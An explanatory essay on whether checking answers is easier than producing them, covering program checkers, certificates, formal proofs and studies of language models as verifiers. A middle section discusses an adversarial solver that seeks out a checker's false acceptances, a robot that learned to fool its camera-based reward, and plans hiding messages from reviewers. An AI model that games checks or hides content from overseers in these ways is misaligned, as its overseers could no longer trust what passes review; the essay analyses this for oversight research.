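Kompella and Adleman designed a checker for an operation used in RSA encryption, which raises a number a to a power b and keeps the remainder after division by m. Their checker needs far fewer calls to the program being checked. It uses the rule a^b × a^f = a^(b+f). To check that 3^5 has remainder 5 after division by 7, the checker might choose f = 2 at random and run the program for 3^2 and 3^7, which have remainders 2 and 3. Since 5 × 2 = 10 also has remainder 3, the answer passes. A claimed remainder of 4 would fail, because 4 × 2 = 8 has remainder 1, not 3.

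This comparison alone would miss a consistent error. If the program always returned a^(2b) instead of a^b, every comparison would still match. The checker therefore starts from cases it can work out itself, such as a^1 = a, and uses them to test larger and larger powers. For an exponent b, the number of calls grows as log log b, while the fastest method Kompella and Adleman knew of takes on the order of log b multiplications. If b has 2,048 binary digits, log log b is about 11 and log b is about 2,048, though the actual counts include constant factors.

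Checks can be even faster if an answer only has to be nearly right. Ergün and colleagues check a supposedly sorted list by picking entries at random and running a binary search for each, which repeatedly halves the part of the list where the entry could be. All the entries that such a search would find must be in increasing order relative to one another, so if nearly all the searches succeed, the list is probably close to sorted.

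To check whether a list of a million different numbers is sorted, a program can pick entries at random and run a binary search for each, which takes about 20 comparisons. If the search would fail for 1% of entries, 300 searches would miss all of them only about 5% of the time and would take about 6,000 comparisons in total. But the check would almost certainly miss two swapped neighbours in an otherwise sorted list.

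The output of a sorting program can be in order and still contain the wrong numbers. *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* (Gyurova, 2015) gives the example of sorting 1, 5, 2 and getting 1, 2, 4 because a hardware fault changed the 5. A check of the order alone accepts this output. Also checking that every output number occurs in the input rejects it, but still accepts 1, 2, 2. A complete check must also compare how often each number occurs in the input and the output.

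### Certifying algorithms

A program checker has to work with a program's ordinary output. A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning a certificate w along with its answer y. The checker accepts only if w proves that y is correct for the input x.

Alkassar and colleagues use the example of colouring the points of a graph red or blue so that every line joins two different colours. An ordinary program returns only "yes" or "no" to whether this is possible. If the answer is "yes", a certifying program returns the colouring, and the checker goes through the lines once to confirm that each joins two different colours. If the answer is "no", it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. In a loop of five points, for example, colours starting with red must run red, blue, red, blue, red, which leaves two red points joined where the loop closes, however the rest of the graph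 is coloured.

An odd loop rules out every colouring at once, whereas each test of a single colouring rules out only that one, as with the £47 bill.

#### The LEDA planarity bug

The software library LEDA adopted certificates after a bug in its test for planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Its developers added the test in 1991, after trying it on a small number of graphs. In 1993, a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took several days to find the bug.

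The program already produced a drawing when it found a graph planar, so users could check a "yes", but they had no way to check a "no". The remedy came from Kazimierz Kuratowski's 1930 theorem that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines. One pattern is five points all joined to each other, and the other is two groups of three points, with each point joined to all three in the other group.

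When LEDA's revised program reports that a graph is not planar, it also points out one of Kuratowski's two patterns in the graph. A user who knows that neither pattern can be drawn without crossings can check the result by tracing the pattern's lines. They don't need the harder half of Kuratowski's theorem, which guarantees that every non-planar graph contains one of the two. Mehlhorn (2014), in *Certifying Algorithms*, credits a 1997 paper with a method for finding the pattern in linear time, so finding it adds little to the running time of the original test.

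#### Maximum matching and the missing test

A certificate can also prove that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a dating service has six clients, A to F. A is compatible with B, C and D, while D, E and F are all compatible with each other. The service wants as many pairs as possible, with nobody in more than one pair. A program returns A–B and E–F, which leaves C and D without a partner. The service needs to know whether another arrangement could make three pairs.

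The certificate gives each client a number: 1 for A, 2 for D, E and F, and 0 for B and C. The checker confirms that every compatible pair either includes a client numbered 1 or joins two clients with the same number, 2 or higher. Computer scientists call such a numbering an odd-set cover. A can be in only one pair, and D, E and F can form only one pair among themselves, so two pairs is the maximum and the program's answer is the best possible.

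If n_i clients have the number i, a valid set contains at most n_1 pairs plus the sum of n_i/2 over every i from 2 upwards, with each term rounded down. Jack Edmonds proved that there is always a numbering, called an odd-set cover, for which the largest valid set reaches this limit. The checker goes through the clients and compatible pairs once, without searching for a better arrangement.

The checker also has to confirm that nobody appears in two pairs. Alkassar and colleagues report that a version of this checker in a published book on LEDA left out that test. In the example, the faulty checker would accept A–B and A–C because there are two pairs, as the limit requires, and the certificate is valid, even though A appears in both pairs. The program was short and the theorem behind it was sound, but the program failed to evaluate part of the relation R.

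Gyurova notes that a checker can sometimes do without a certificate by running one more round of the solver's algorithm from the proposed answer. For many problems, the answer is optimal if that round finds no improvement. On practical inputs, Gyurova puts the checker at about 1,000 times faster than the solver for maximum matching, a million times faster for linear programming and 35 times faster for sorting. The checker was meant to run on a reliable machine and catch errors from unreliable hardware, so reusing part of the solver's algorithm mattered less than it would if the aim were to catch software bugs.

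#### Duality in linear programming

Linear programming means maximising or minimising a total subject to limits, where every formula is a sum of multiples of the unknowns. Suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread, earning £3 per tray, and y trays of cake, earning £5 per tray. Oven time limits it to x + y ≤ 4, and its sugar supply limits it to x + 3y ≤ 6. Neither x nor y can be negative.

A solver returns three trays of bread and one of cake, which earn £14. This plan meets both limits, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6. To show that no plan earns more, the solver also returns two multipliers, 2 for the oven limit and 1 for the sugar limit. Doubling the oven limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the sugar limit gives 3x + 5y ≤ 14. The left side is the bakery's profit, so every plan that meets both limits earns at most £14.

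Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, which mathematicians call the dual. Whenever a linear program has an optimal answer, the dual has one too, and it proves that the first is optimal. For a problem with m limits and n unknowns, the checker needs only about 2mn multiplications, plus a comparison of the two totals. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found either set of numbers.

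Commercial software has produced answers that even half of this check would catch. Mehlhorn describes a run in which Mathematica 4.2 had to minimise x subject to both x = 1 and x = 2. It returned x = 2, which violates x = 1.

Some certificates are long. When a 3-SAT formula has no solution, a solver can return a step-by-step proof that none exists, but Gyurova notes that producing or checking such a proof often takes longer than the original solving.

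### Machine-checked proofs

Mehlhorn says he used to trust LEDA's checkers because they were so simple, but the matching checker was missing a test. Alkassar and colleagues therefore used proof software to verify a corrected version. They proved that the code accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the theorem's conditions, proved the theorem itself, and combined the two results. This was feasible because the checker is much simpler than the matching algorithm, which they didn't need to verify.

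A formal proof can serve as a certificate for any answer whose correctness can be stated as a theorem and proved. Every step follows a fixed rule, so a small program called a kernel can check it. For example, given "if p, then q" and "p", the kernel accepts "q". It rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. A person or an AI model may find the proof by guesswork, because the kernel will reject a bad guess rather than accept a false theorem.

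*Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) shows how far the search can be separated from the check. Sorting networks are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, and a computer search had established how small some of them can be. The researchers recorded the results of about 70 million search steps in a 27-gigabyte file. They wrote a checker that uses the file without assuming it is correct, and proved the checker correct in the proof system Coq. Skipping the search made checking several orders of magnitude faster.

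The check still depends on the kernel being correct and on the formal statement meaning what people intended. The kernel must also check every step, so a long proof can take a lot of computation. Until recently, though, writing the proof in enough detail for a machine was usually the most demanding part.

#### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof passed Lean's checks. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (Gil Kalai, 2026) discuss the result.

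The conjecture concerns the shapes that linear programs define. The bakery's possible plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2), and any two corners are at most two edges apart. With more products and more limits, the region becomes a many-dimensional polyhedron. According to the conjecture, the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of limits. The disproof means that no polynomial bound holds for every polyhedron.

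This affects the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs by moving from corner to corner along the edges. Even if the method always chose the best next edge, the number of moves could grow faster than any polynomial in the worst case.

A disproof has to cover infinitely many polyhedra, because a larger polynomial would always cover the path lengths measured on any single one. A formal proof can do this in a finite number of steps.

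#### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proofs for ordinary software are also taking less work to write. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes found and patched bugs before completing the proof.

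These proofs cover only specific properties of the software. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and it doesn't rule out wrong results that cause no memory error.

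## The view that checking is not easier in general

Those checks all rely on shortcuts that someone found, but some tasks have no shortcut that always works. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses one such task in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* to argue that people have generalised from unrepresentative problems.

### Wentworth's argument

People who have spent a lot of time on P versus NP often come to feel that checking is easier than solving. For example, testing a password is easier than guessing it, and testing a solution to some equations is easier than finding one. Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so an intuition formed from NP leaves out the problems that could contradict it. He thinks the lesson should be the much less impressive claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification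 is easier than generation".

Even that claim is slightly too strong, because some problems in NP, such as adding two numbers, take about as much work to check as to solve. A proof that P ≠ NP would show only that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check. That would still be worth knowing, because the definition of NP doesn't guarantee that any such problems exist.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, one critic argued that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience, not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and catching a fraud often takes a tiny fraction of the effort of committing it. A defender of the post replied that everyday experience is selective too, because people tend to outsource the tasks whose results are easiest to judge. This is plausible, but neither side had evidence of how common such tasks are.

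Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* discusses his disagreement with Christiano over delegating work. A comment on that post extends the argument about NP by claiming that most real-world problems lie outside NP. Its example is choosing the fridge that best serves one's long-term values, a criterion nobody can easily turn into a formula. But a shopper who had such a formula could score every fridge in the shop and pick the best, so checking and solving would both be easy once someone had done the difficult work of writing down R.

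### The halting example

Wentworth's counterexample does have a precise R. The solver has to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, and the checker has to decide whether a given program halts.

The solver's task is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" once will do. The checker's task is impossible in general, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could take any program and any input and always correctly report whether the program halts on that input. Someone could then write a program D that works as follows:

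1. D takes the text of a program P as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text.
3. If H reports that P halts, D runs forever. If H reports that P runs forever, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

This rules out a single checker that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to check. Anyone can see that the "hello" program halts, and a simple checker could safely accept every program that has no loops and never calls itself. A checker could also run the program and wait, which would eventually confirm that a halting program halts, but there is no general way to calculate how long to wait before giving up.

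Re-solving doesn't help here either, because infinitely many programs halt, and a checker who writes a second one learns nothing about the first. When a problem has only one correct answer, the checker can always solve it again and compare the results. One commenter noted that the solver's advantage would disappear if the task were to list every correct answer, because the checker could then compare the solver's list with their own.

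Another commenter objected that Wentworth had changed the meaning of "generate". In 3-SAT, the solver has to find an assignment for a formula someone else chose, whereas in the halting example the solver chooses the program that the checker has to judge. The two cases do differ, but tasks of the second kind are common. When someone commissions a program or a contract, for example, the solver chooses what the checker must examine.

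Sometimes checking is harder than solving only because the solver has withheld information. One commenter gave the example of producing a semiprime, the product of two primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for its factors, and the search becomes far harder as the numbers grow. If the solver also supplies 89 and 97, the checker can multiply them and test that both are prime, which a computer can do quickly even for large numbers.

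In the halting example, the number of steps the program takes is a similar certificate. If the solver states that a program halts within 1,000 steps, the checker can run it for 1,000 steps to confirm this. Wentworth's example therefore depends on the solver handing over only the program. The check would still be slow for a program that takes trillions of steps.

### Asking for a clearer answer

The critic who had cited everyday experience accepted that the halting problem is unsolvable but doubted that it matters much in practice. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The solver can easily make a 12-inch pile. If the solver instead makes one 6.0000001 inches tall, judging it would take very precise instruments and a stricter definition of "tall", but the checker can ask for a taller pile.

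The same reply works for programs. A solver might submit a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. To determine whether the program halts, the checker would have to determine whether the axioms are consistent, but it can ask for a different program instead.

A checker that accepted only programs without loops would reject most useful software. It can accept more if the solver supplies a certificate for each loop, which is a whole number that shrinks on every pass and can't fall below zero. Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers has such a certificate. The method divides the first number by the second, keeps the second number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Starting from 48 and 18, it gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The remainder is always smaller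 than the divisor, so the second number keeps shrinking and the method halts for every pair.

Another commenter described websites that do something similar. HTML, the code behind web pages, can contain harmful instructions that are hard to spot, so most sites don't let users enter it directly. They offer a simpler formatting language instead, which makes it much easier to ensure that what users write is harmless.

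Asking again assumes that the solver is able and willing to produce a clear case. That is a safe assumption for sand, but some jobs may need a program that halts even though nobody can find a simple argument that it does. The checker would then keep rejecting programs that work. Asking again also assumes that bad answers look doubtful to the checker, so that it knows when to ask.

### A solver that works against the checker

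The post's defender disputed this last assumption. A solver trying to get bad work accepted has no reason to submit doubtful cases. It will look for bad answers that seem clearly right, including ones that would fool the person who designed the check.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. If a solver makes honest mistakes in 10% of its programs, only about one in 900 accepted programs will be wrong. But if a solver submits 100 different wrong programs, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Asking for another program after each rejection gives the solver those attempts. A solver with its own copy of the checker could make them in private and submit only a program that passes.

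None of this helps a solver if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. A checker that correctly rejects every program with loops or self-calls will never accept one that runs forever, however many programs the solver submits. Asking again is therefore safe with such a checker, whatever the solver. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, safety depends on the solver not seeking out those mistakes. A solver can seek them out without hostile intent. For example, the simulated robot that placed its hand between the camera and the object had only learned to do what people rewarded.

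The critic expected that even if a trick fooled the checker, someone else could point it out, and asked for examples where this would fail. The defender replied that people wouldn't notice tricks that were too subtle for them, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that such tricks are rare.

The critic answered by citing the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognise the attacks in some of the entries fairly quickly once someone had explained them. The critic's stronger point was that people don't have to rely on their own judgement with software, because someone who claims to have found a security flaw can prove it by attacking the system, even if nobody else follows the reasoning. But this only works for flaws that someone has already found.

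### Why a precisely defined check can be hard

Some checks are hard even when the solver is honest and everyone agrees on exactly what counts as correct. A certificate helps with only some of these checks.

#### The claim covers every input

The claim that a program has no bugs covers every input the program might receive. For example, suppose a program averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum, on a system that can store numbers up to 2,147,483,647. It gives the right answer for 10 and 20. But if both numbers are 1,500,000,000, their sum is too large to store. On many systems the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program returns −647,483,648. Testing every pair of non-negative numbers at a billion pairs per second would take about 146 years.

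By contrast, a single failing pair proves that the program has a bug, and anyone can confirm it by running the program on that pair. In complexity theory, co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short, quickly checkable proof. One commenter on Wentworth's post compared such problems to deciding whether a plan is free of hidden messages. Someone who finds a message can show it to others, but it isn't easy to confirm from the plan alone that there is none.

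A certificate can help a lot here, especially if the solver writes the program with the proof in mind. If a is the smaller number, the program can compute a + (b − a)/2 instead. The difference b − a is at most b, and adding half of it to a never gives more than b, so no step can produce a number too large to store. This short proof rules out the error for every pair. A program written without a proof in mind may not have one this short.

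The critic similarly argued that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. The critic proposed having AI systems look for flaws, since people can easily confirm a flaw once it has been found. Another commenter replied that fixing one reported flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

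A search that finds no flaw is still some evidence that there isn't one. If a program has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and the search would detect a flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. But the search would be less likely to detect a flaw designed to escape it.

#### The claim is that nothing better exists

A checker can confirm that a round trip through 20 towns is at most 500 km long by adding up 20 distances. But to confirm that it is the shortest possible, the checker must rule out every alternative, and there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips. A solver might find the shortest one early by chance, without knowing it was the shortest, and the checker would still have to rule out all the others.

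A certificate can sometimes rule them out together, as the multipliers do for the bakery's profit. Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a square, with roads of 10 km along the sides and 14 km across the diagonals. Every round trip uses two roads at each town, and those two roads total at least 20 km. Adding these totals for the four towns gives at least 80 km. This sum counts each road in the trip twice, so no round trip can be shorter than 40 km. The trip around the square is exactly 40 km, so it is the shortest.

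This argument doesn't work for every map. Suppose six towns form two groups of three, with 1 km between towns in the same group and 100 km between towns in different groups. The same calculation shows only that a round trip takes at least 6 km. The shortest takes 204 km, because every round trip has to cross between the groups at least twice. This gives a short proof for this map, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every map.

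#### The output takes as long to read as to produce

To confirm that a list of a million names has been reversed correctly, a checker has to read the whole list, because any name it skips could be out of place. Checking therefore takes about as much work as reversing the list, as in Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers.

A certificate can't remove this work, because it gives the checker more to read and the checker still has to read every name. Sampling is faster but, as with the check for sorted lists, it would almost certainly miss a single wrong name.

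#### The check needs the same knowledge as the answer

Suppose a solver translates the German sentence "Das Gift wirkt schnell" as "The gift works quickly". "Gift" is German for poison, but the English is fluent, so a checker who knows no German has no reason to doubt it. A checker who knows enough German to spot the mistake could have translated the sentence without the solver.

A certificate can supply some of the missing knowledge. The solver could attach the dictionary entry for "Gift", which would expose this mistake. But many words have several meanings, and choosing between them takes more knowledge of German than a dictionary entry provides.

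In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that there are exceptions to the rule that evaluation is easier. His example is that signing your name is much easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. Digital signatures, as an audience member pointed out, work the other way round, because cryptographers designed them so that producing one takes a secret key but anyone can verify it without that key.

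Leike asks whether the exceptions include the tasks people care about. At least one exception is such a task, because most people who delegate programming want to know that the result has no serious security flaws.

### Program analysis and program verification

A result in computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute, may seem to contradict Wentworth. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formally proves the common belief stated in its title. Like Wentworth's argument, the proof relies on the halting problem.

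Analysis here means finding a true statement about a given program, and verification means checking a proposed one. An analyser takes a program and returns a statement from a fixed collection, such as "the output is between 1 and 5". A verifier takes a program and a statement, and returns "true" or "don't know". Both must always finish. An analyser is sound if it never returns a false statement, and a verifier is sound if it never returns "true" for one.

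Cousot and colleagues show that one can always turn an analyser into an equally powerful verifier. The verifier runs the analyser and tests whether the result implies the proposed statement. For instance, if the analyser returns "the output is between 1 and 5", the verifier can confirm that the output is at most 10. This method re-solves the problem and then compares the result with the statement, so it takes at least as much work as the analysis.

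The reverse is possible if the collection of statements is finite. The analyser tries each statement on the verifier and returns the strongest one it accepts, much as a shopper could try all 13 possible numbers of notebooks. For this to work, the verifier has to meet three conditions:

- it accepts at least one statement about every program
- if it accepts a statement, it also accepts every weaker statement in the collection that follows from it
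- if it accepts two statements, it also accepts their combination, when the collection includes one

With infinitely many statements, a verifier can exist without an equally powerful analyser. The proof uses the statements "on input 0, this program halts within n steps", for every whole number n, together with one statement that is true of every program. To check a halting statement, the verifier only has to run the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the exact number of steps for every program that halts on input 0, and the always-true statement for every program that doesn't. It would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

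Cousot and colleagues state this result for every infinite collection, which is too strong. One counterexample is the collection of statements "this program is at most n characters long". An analyser can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the verifier accepts, which the first condition guarantees will eventually happen. The proof shows only that analysis is harder for some infinite collections, including the one about halting times.

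Cousot and colleagues also confirm that verification has limits. They apply Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to statements that depend only on a program's input-output behaviour, such as "the output is never more than 100". If a collection of such statements includes one that is true of some programs but not others, no sound verifier can confirm all the true ones. It must sometimes return "don't know" about a program that satisfies the statement being checked. Nor can any analyser always find the strongest true statement.

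The theorem and Wentworth's example are compatible because they differ in how the program is chosen and what the checker receives. In the theorem, the program is fixed in advance, and the verifier receives a number n that determines how long to run it. In Wentworth's example, the solver chooses the program, and the checker receives no such number. If the solver supplied one, the checker would have the same easy task as the verifier. Without n, a verifier that had to decide whether the program ever halts would face the halting problem.

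## The view that a language model's checking is limited by its solving

A language model has no fixed checking procedure, unlike Freivalds' check, which always multiplies by a random column, or a proof kernel, which only checks the proof it is given. Asked whether five notebooks is the right answer to the shopping problem, a model may add up the bill, or it may solve the equation again and compare. People who hold the third view think that models often re-solve and are therefore poor checkers on problems they can't solve.

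Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report direct evidence of this in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions without the correct answers, and the models tended to solve each problem themselves and compare the results. A language model then reviewed the reasoning and found that, on hard problems, 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected a correct answer contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. Re-solving therefore accounts for many of these false rejections, but probably not most.

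A checker that re-solves a problem and gets it wrong will reject a correct candidate. It will also accept a wrong one if the solver made the same mistake, as with the swapped prices.

### The self-correction debate

This view grew out of a debate over self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and then answers again. By 2023, several papers had reported large improvements from it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these improvements came from using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without the correct answers, accuracy fell. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

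The size of the drop depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points in the first round when told to report any serious problems, but only half a point, or one question in 200, when asked to verify the answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right answer in the first place. In asking this, they assume that answering and checking draw on the same ability. But a shopper who adds up the bill after solving the equation may catch a mistake they couldn't have avoided.

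Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 with an ordinary program as the checker of GPT-4's own attempts. There were four tasks, with 100 problems each:

- Game of 24, which is to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24
- graph colouring, which is to colour the points of a graph so that no line joins two of the same colour
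- Blocksworld, which is to plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given way
- Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names of the actions and objects disguised

In both setups, GPT-4 kept trying until the checker accepted an attempt or 15 rounds had passed.

| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Program as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
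| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Checking a graph colouring takes only one pass over the edges, but GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and it often cited edges that weren't in the graph. It seems to have attempted the easy check and got it wrong, rather than re-solving the problem. In Game of 24, it sometimes correctly worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

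Stechly and colleagues argued that a problem's complexity should hardly affect the performance of a model that works by something like approximate retrieval. On this account, we shouldn't expect a language model to check colourings well just because graph colouring is in NP.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they tested are several generations old. But checking also has a limit that comes from arithmetic and applies to any model.

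### Precision depends on the solver

Let p be the solver's accuracy, t the checker's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. Out of 1,000 answers, 1,000p are correct, and the checker accepts 1,000pt of those. The other 1,000(1 − p) are wrong, and it accepts 1,000(1 − p)f of those. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Lu and colleagues introduced *verifier gain*, which is precision minus p. It is the improvement from keeping only the answers that the checker accepts. The table shows precision and verifier gain for a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

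| Solver accuracy | Correct answers accepted per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 810 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 225 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The same checker is excellent with a solver that is right half the time and nearly useless with one that is right 1% of the time. The weaker solver produces so many wrong answers that even if the checker accepts only a small share of them, they outnumber the correct ones. This happens whether or not the checker re-solves the problem.

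The formula is easier to use with odds. When the checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct rise by a factor of t/f, which is 9 here. If a solver's answers have odds of 1 to 9 of being correct, the accepted ones have odds of 1 to 1. A checker with t equal to f doesn't change the odds, even if it accepts every correct answer. The gain in accuracy is largest when p = 1/(1 + √(t/f)), which is 0.25 for this checker. It is smaller at higher p because there is less room for improvement, and at lower p because few of the solver's answers are correct.

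Real checkers can be much worse than the one in the table. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500. On average, the models accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so t/f was only about 1.8. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised both rates, to 95.5% and 53.4%, and slightly lowered t/f. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking the majority of nine cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%, compared with a single verdict.

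### Sampling until an answer passes

One might hope to make up for a weak solver by sampling answers until the checker accepts one. Each attempt passes with probability s = p·t + (1 − p)·f. Whichever attempt passes first, the probability that it is correct is p·t/s, which is the precision. With at most N attempts, the probability of ending up with a correct answer is therefore:

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

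The second factor is the probability that at least one attempt passes. It can't exceed 1, so no number of attempts can raise the success rate above the precision. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds when one draws N answers and picks at random among those that pass.

Suppose p is 0.1, with the same checker as in the table. The success rate is 9% with one attempt, 43% with ten, and almost exactly 50% with 50. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 answers is correct, but the checker can't reliably identify a correct one.

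A better checker can improve results a lot. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench V2, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, a perfect checker choosing among the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard would reach 98.9%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already described this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, for programs that have to pass a set of tests. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however much computing power it uses. When they also counted the harm done by wrong programs that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. This is because the problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

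The limit disappears when f is zero, as with a sound proof kernel. Precision is then 1 as long as the solver is sometimes right and the checker accepts some of its correct answers.

False rejections also matter when attempts are limited. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixed bugs in real software projects while a language model scored each fix. When the agent had one attempt per bug, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and the agent could not try again.

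#### Why averages can mislead

The resampling formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a solver always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, and the checker has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on all of them. Overall accuracy is 0.5, so 90% of the answers accepted in a single round are correct. But if the solver resamples each problem until the checker accepts an answer, only 50% of the final answers are correct, the same as without the checker, because the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to every problem the solver can't solve.

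Real problems vary in a similar way. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Verifier gain within and across model families

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain on nine benchmarks. Most of the checking comparisons use the 21 of their 37 models that had been through post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. To test whether verifier gain predicts actual improvement, they took 144 pairs of solver and checker and let each solver try up to ten times per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the improvement matched verifier gain more closely with ten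 attempts than with three. The half-and-half example shows that the predicted gain can still be too optimistic for a benchmark with both easy and very hard problems.

Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model in its family (such as one size of Llama 3 checking another), and largest when it checked models from other families. Better solvers didn't gain more from checking their own answers.

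Lu and colleagues suspected that models favour reasoning that resembles their own. They represented the meaning of each solution as a list of numbers, and used these lists to measure how similar each pair of models' solutions were. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Across families, greater similarity also went with smaller gains.

Another explanation they propose is that newer models already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can catch, asking it to check again won't add much. However, a search for phrases can't show whether the checking worked. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models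 Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later analyses suggesting that most such passages have little effect on the final answer.

Part of the pattern may also arise because strong solvers have less room to improve. A solver that is right 95% of the time can't gain more than five percentage points from any checker. A strong model checking its own answers is checking a strong solver, while the other model families it checks include weaker solvers. Strong models would therefore tend to show smaller gains on their own answers even if they judged every model's work equally well.

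False acceptance rates don't depend on p in this way, and strong solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family. But strong solvers' mistakes may also be harder for anyone to detect. *Verification Mirage*, the study of medical images, allowed for this and still found that models accepted their own errors more often, so similarity between solver and checker probably matters.

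### Easier problems and stronger solvers

Zhou and colleagues examined problem difficulty, solver strength and checker strength separately, using 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They counted a problem as easy if most of the 15 models could usually solve it.

Checkers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems. This fits the third view, because a checker that solves a problem correctly will recognise a correct answer. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the checkers rejected.

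The model that produced a wrong answer mattered more to whether the checker rejected it. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. If each solver were right half the time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) would be 0.76 for the weak solver and 0.55 for the strong one, only slightly above the strong solver's 0.50 accuracy without checking.

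Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes each solver makes. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong solver might overlook a case early, reason consistently from there, and produce a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

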